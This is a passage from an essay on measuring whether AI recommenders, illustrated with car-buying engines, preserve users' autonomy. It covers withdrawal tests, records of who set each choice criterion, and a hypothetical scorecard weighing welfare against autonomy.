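*ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that work closely with people, recommends comparing the user with and without the agent to see whether repeated help leaves her more, equally or less capable of acting on her own. It also suggests comparing agents that help in different ways, such as by acting directly, asking for confirmation first, or coaching the user to reflect.

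The experiments with fractions used a simple version of this withdrawal test, but the test is harder to adapt to choices that have no correct answer. For those choices, researchers could use dominated options. If two cars are identical except that one costs more and uses more fuel, a buyer who picks the more expensive car has made a mistake whatever her tastes are. Researchers could include such cars in a list and test whether people who had used a recommender for a year avoid them as often as a randomly chosen group that never used one.

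They could also test whether a buyer can apply criteria she has just stated. If she says that a quiet car matters most to her and then never looks at the noise ratings, she may have trouble turning her aims into a choice. Ideally, they would repeat the test after a few weeks of practice. The loss is much less serious if her performance recovers quickly than if it stays poor.

The withdrawal test measures whether a person has the mental abilities that Raz thought people need to shape their own lives, not whether she uses them. The retired car reviewer who accepts every recommendation out of laziness would do very well without the engine. A first-time buyer might do badly, even though she told the engine exactly what she cared about, because she had never learned to compare loans.

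It also matters which abilities researchers test. Under Sharma and colleagues' framework, a driver who can no longer calculate fuel costs by hand has probably lost nothing important as long as she has a calculator. She has lost more if she can no longer tell whether a car suits the life she wants. Arithmetic is simpler to test, so a company that wanted a convenient measure could easily test the wrong ability.

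### Whether any instrument shows who set the criteria

McCord defines autonomy by who set the criteria for a choice, and none of these instruments measures that directly. The value-manipulation test in Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark begins after the user has stated her criteria. Sharma and colleagues record when people hand over moral judgments, but they examine single conversations and don't know what anyone valued beforehand. Questionnaires record whether people feel in control, and the reliance measures usually begin with a correct answer that someone else has chosen.

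A choice engine with explicit rules could record some of this information itself. For each criterion, it could note whether the buyer stated it, the engine inferred it from her behavior, or the company preset it. Carla gave her engine rules about savings, noise and styling, so the record would list her as the source of all three. Ruth gave no rules, so the record would list the website as the source of every criterion.

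But Carla never mentioned performance, so her engine also had to assume how much she valued it. No buyer can list everything she cares about, and most of what she leaves out won't affect the result. The engine could find out which assumptions matter by changing them one at a time and ranking the cars again. Suppose it assumed that the gasoline car's extra power was worth $1,000 to Carla, and the hybrid still came out $4,000 ahead. The power would have to be worth more than $5,000 to her for the gasoline car to rank first. If many buyers value it that highly, the engine should ask Carla about it.

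Autonomy could be scored as the share of purchases in which the buyer herself supplied every criterion that could plausibly have changed the recommendation. Companies could manipulate this score, for example by showing buyers a pre-filled form and counting a click on "Continue" as a statement of what they want. An auditor could check for this by randomly varying the pre-filled values. If buyers' stated criteria followed those values, the company would still be setting the criteria.

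Even an accurate record would show only where a criterion came from during that purchase. Carla may favor quiet cars because of an advertisement, or because the same engine has recommended them to her for years. To detect the engine's earlier influence, researchers would need to record people's criteria before they first used it. They could ask a buyer to divide 100 points among price, performance and comfort, then ask again a year later. If she gave price 30 points at first and 54 later, and the engine assumed 60, she would have moved 24 of the 30 points between her first answer and the engine's figure. Her weight of advice would be 0.8, calculated from her criteria instead of her estimates.

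She might have moved because a year of paying bills taught her that price matters, so researchers would again need a comparison group without the engine. Language models are harder to study this way because they often have no explicit list of criteria to record.

### Two recommenders on one scorecard

Suppose someone had built such a record and used it to compare two car recommenders. Express shows a "Best For You" label immediately. Guide shows a recommendation only after the buyer answers questions about savings, performance and comfort. The figures are invented, and the welfare gain is net of the value of the buyer's time.

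| | Express | Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare gain over buying without help | $3,200 | $2,400 |
| Buyer supplied the criteria that mattered | 20% | 75% |
| Buyer knowingly left those criteria to the recommender | 30% | 15% |
| Neither | 50% | 10% |
| Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Avoids dominated cars when the recommender is gone | 52% | 69% |

Among people who never used a recommender, 68 percent avoid dominated cars. Guide therefore did no measurable harm to this skill, while Express seems to have weakened it. Express users nevertheless feel more autonomous, perhaps because the process was easy. A company that relied on the questionnaire would conclude that Express was better on both welfare and autonomy.

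Express is ahead on welfare and Guide is ahead on who set the criteria, so the scorecard doesn't determine which is better overall. One way to decide is to give autonomy a weight after all. Let *w* be the value of a purchase in which the buyer supplied the criteria. Guide has 55 percentage points more of these purchases and a welfare gain that is $800 smaller, so it comes out ahead if

0.55 × *w* > $800,

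which means that *w* must be more than about $1,455. Unlike a combined score, the scorecard lets readers see this tradeoff and disagree about *w* without disputing the measurements.

The answer also depends on how the decision-maker classifies people who knowingly delegated. Sunstein would object to treating them as if they had lost something. If their purchases also count as their own, the totals are 50 percent for Express and 90 percent for Guide. The difference shrinks to 40 points, and Guide ranks higher only if *w* is more than $2,000. McCord might refuse to count these purchases because the recommender still set the standards.

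A decision-maker who doesn't want to assign a dollar value to autonomy could use thresholds. If at least 60 percent of purchases must be the buyer's own, counting purchases by those who knowingly delegated, only Guide qualifies. At 40 percent both qualify, and Express is the better choice because its welfare gain is higher. But thresholds can rule out every option. If a recommender must reach 60 percent and also save buyers at least $2,500, neither qualifies. Thresholds also exaggerate small differences, since a recommender at 59 percent fails and one at 60 percent passes.

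The right threshold presumably depends on the choice. For an electricity tariff, it hardly matters who supplied the criterion of a low price. It matters more for cars, because people care about different things, and far more when a patient has to choose between a longer life and a less painful one. A hospital might reasonably reject a recommender like Express for that decision, even if it produced better average results, but use the same kind of recommender to schedule appointments.

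The existing instruments already require someone to judge which decisions are important. Sturgeon and colleagues penalize assistants for making important life decisions but not for making trivial ones. Sharma and colleagues' grading scheme treats help with low-stakes or technical tasks as harmless. People will disagree about borderline cases, such as choosing a car, which may be a way to get to work for one person and the most important thing another owns.

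Scoring each recommender separately can also miss a loss of autonomy that builds up across several of them. One system might choose a person's car, another her insurance and a third her investments, and each might pass a lenient threshold because its own decisions seem minor. To find out whether she still runs much of her own life, researchers would have to follow her across all the systems she uses. That would require far more information about her than a single company usually has, and collecting it would put her privacy at risk.

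How well separate results work also depends on who is choosing. MIT Media Lab publishes separate results for different areas and lets readers decide which matter to them. This suits a buyer choosing a recommender for herself, who can look at both columns and pick Express if she finds cars boring. But an employer selecting one pension adviser for the whole staff has to choose a weight or a threshold for other people.
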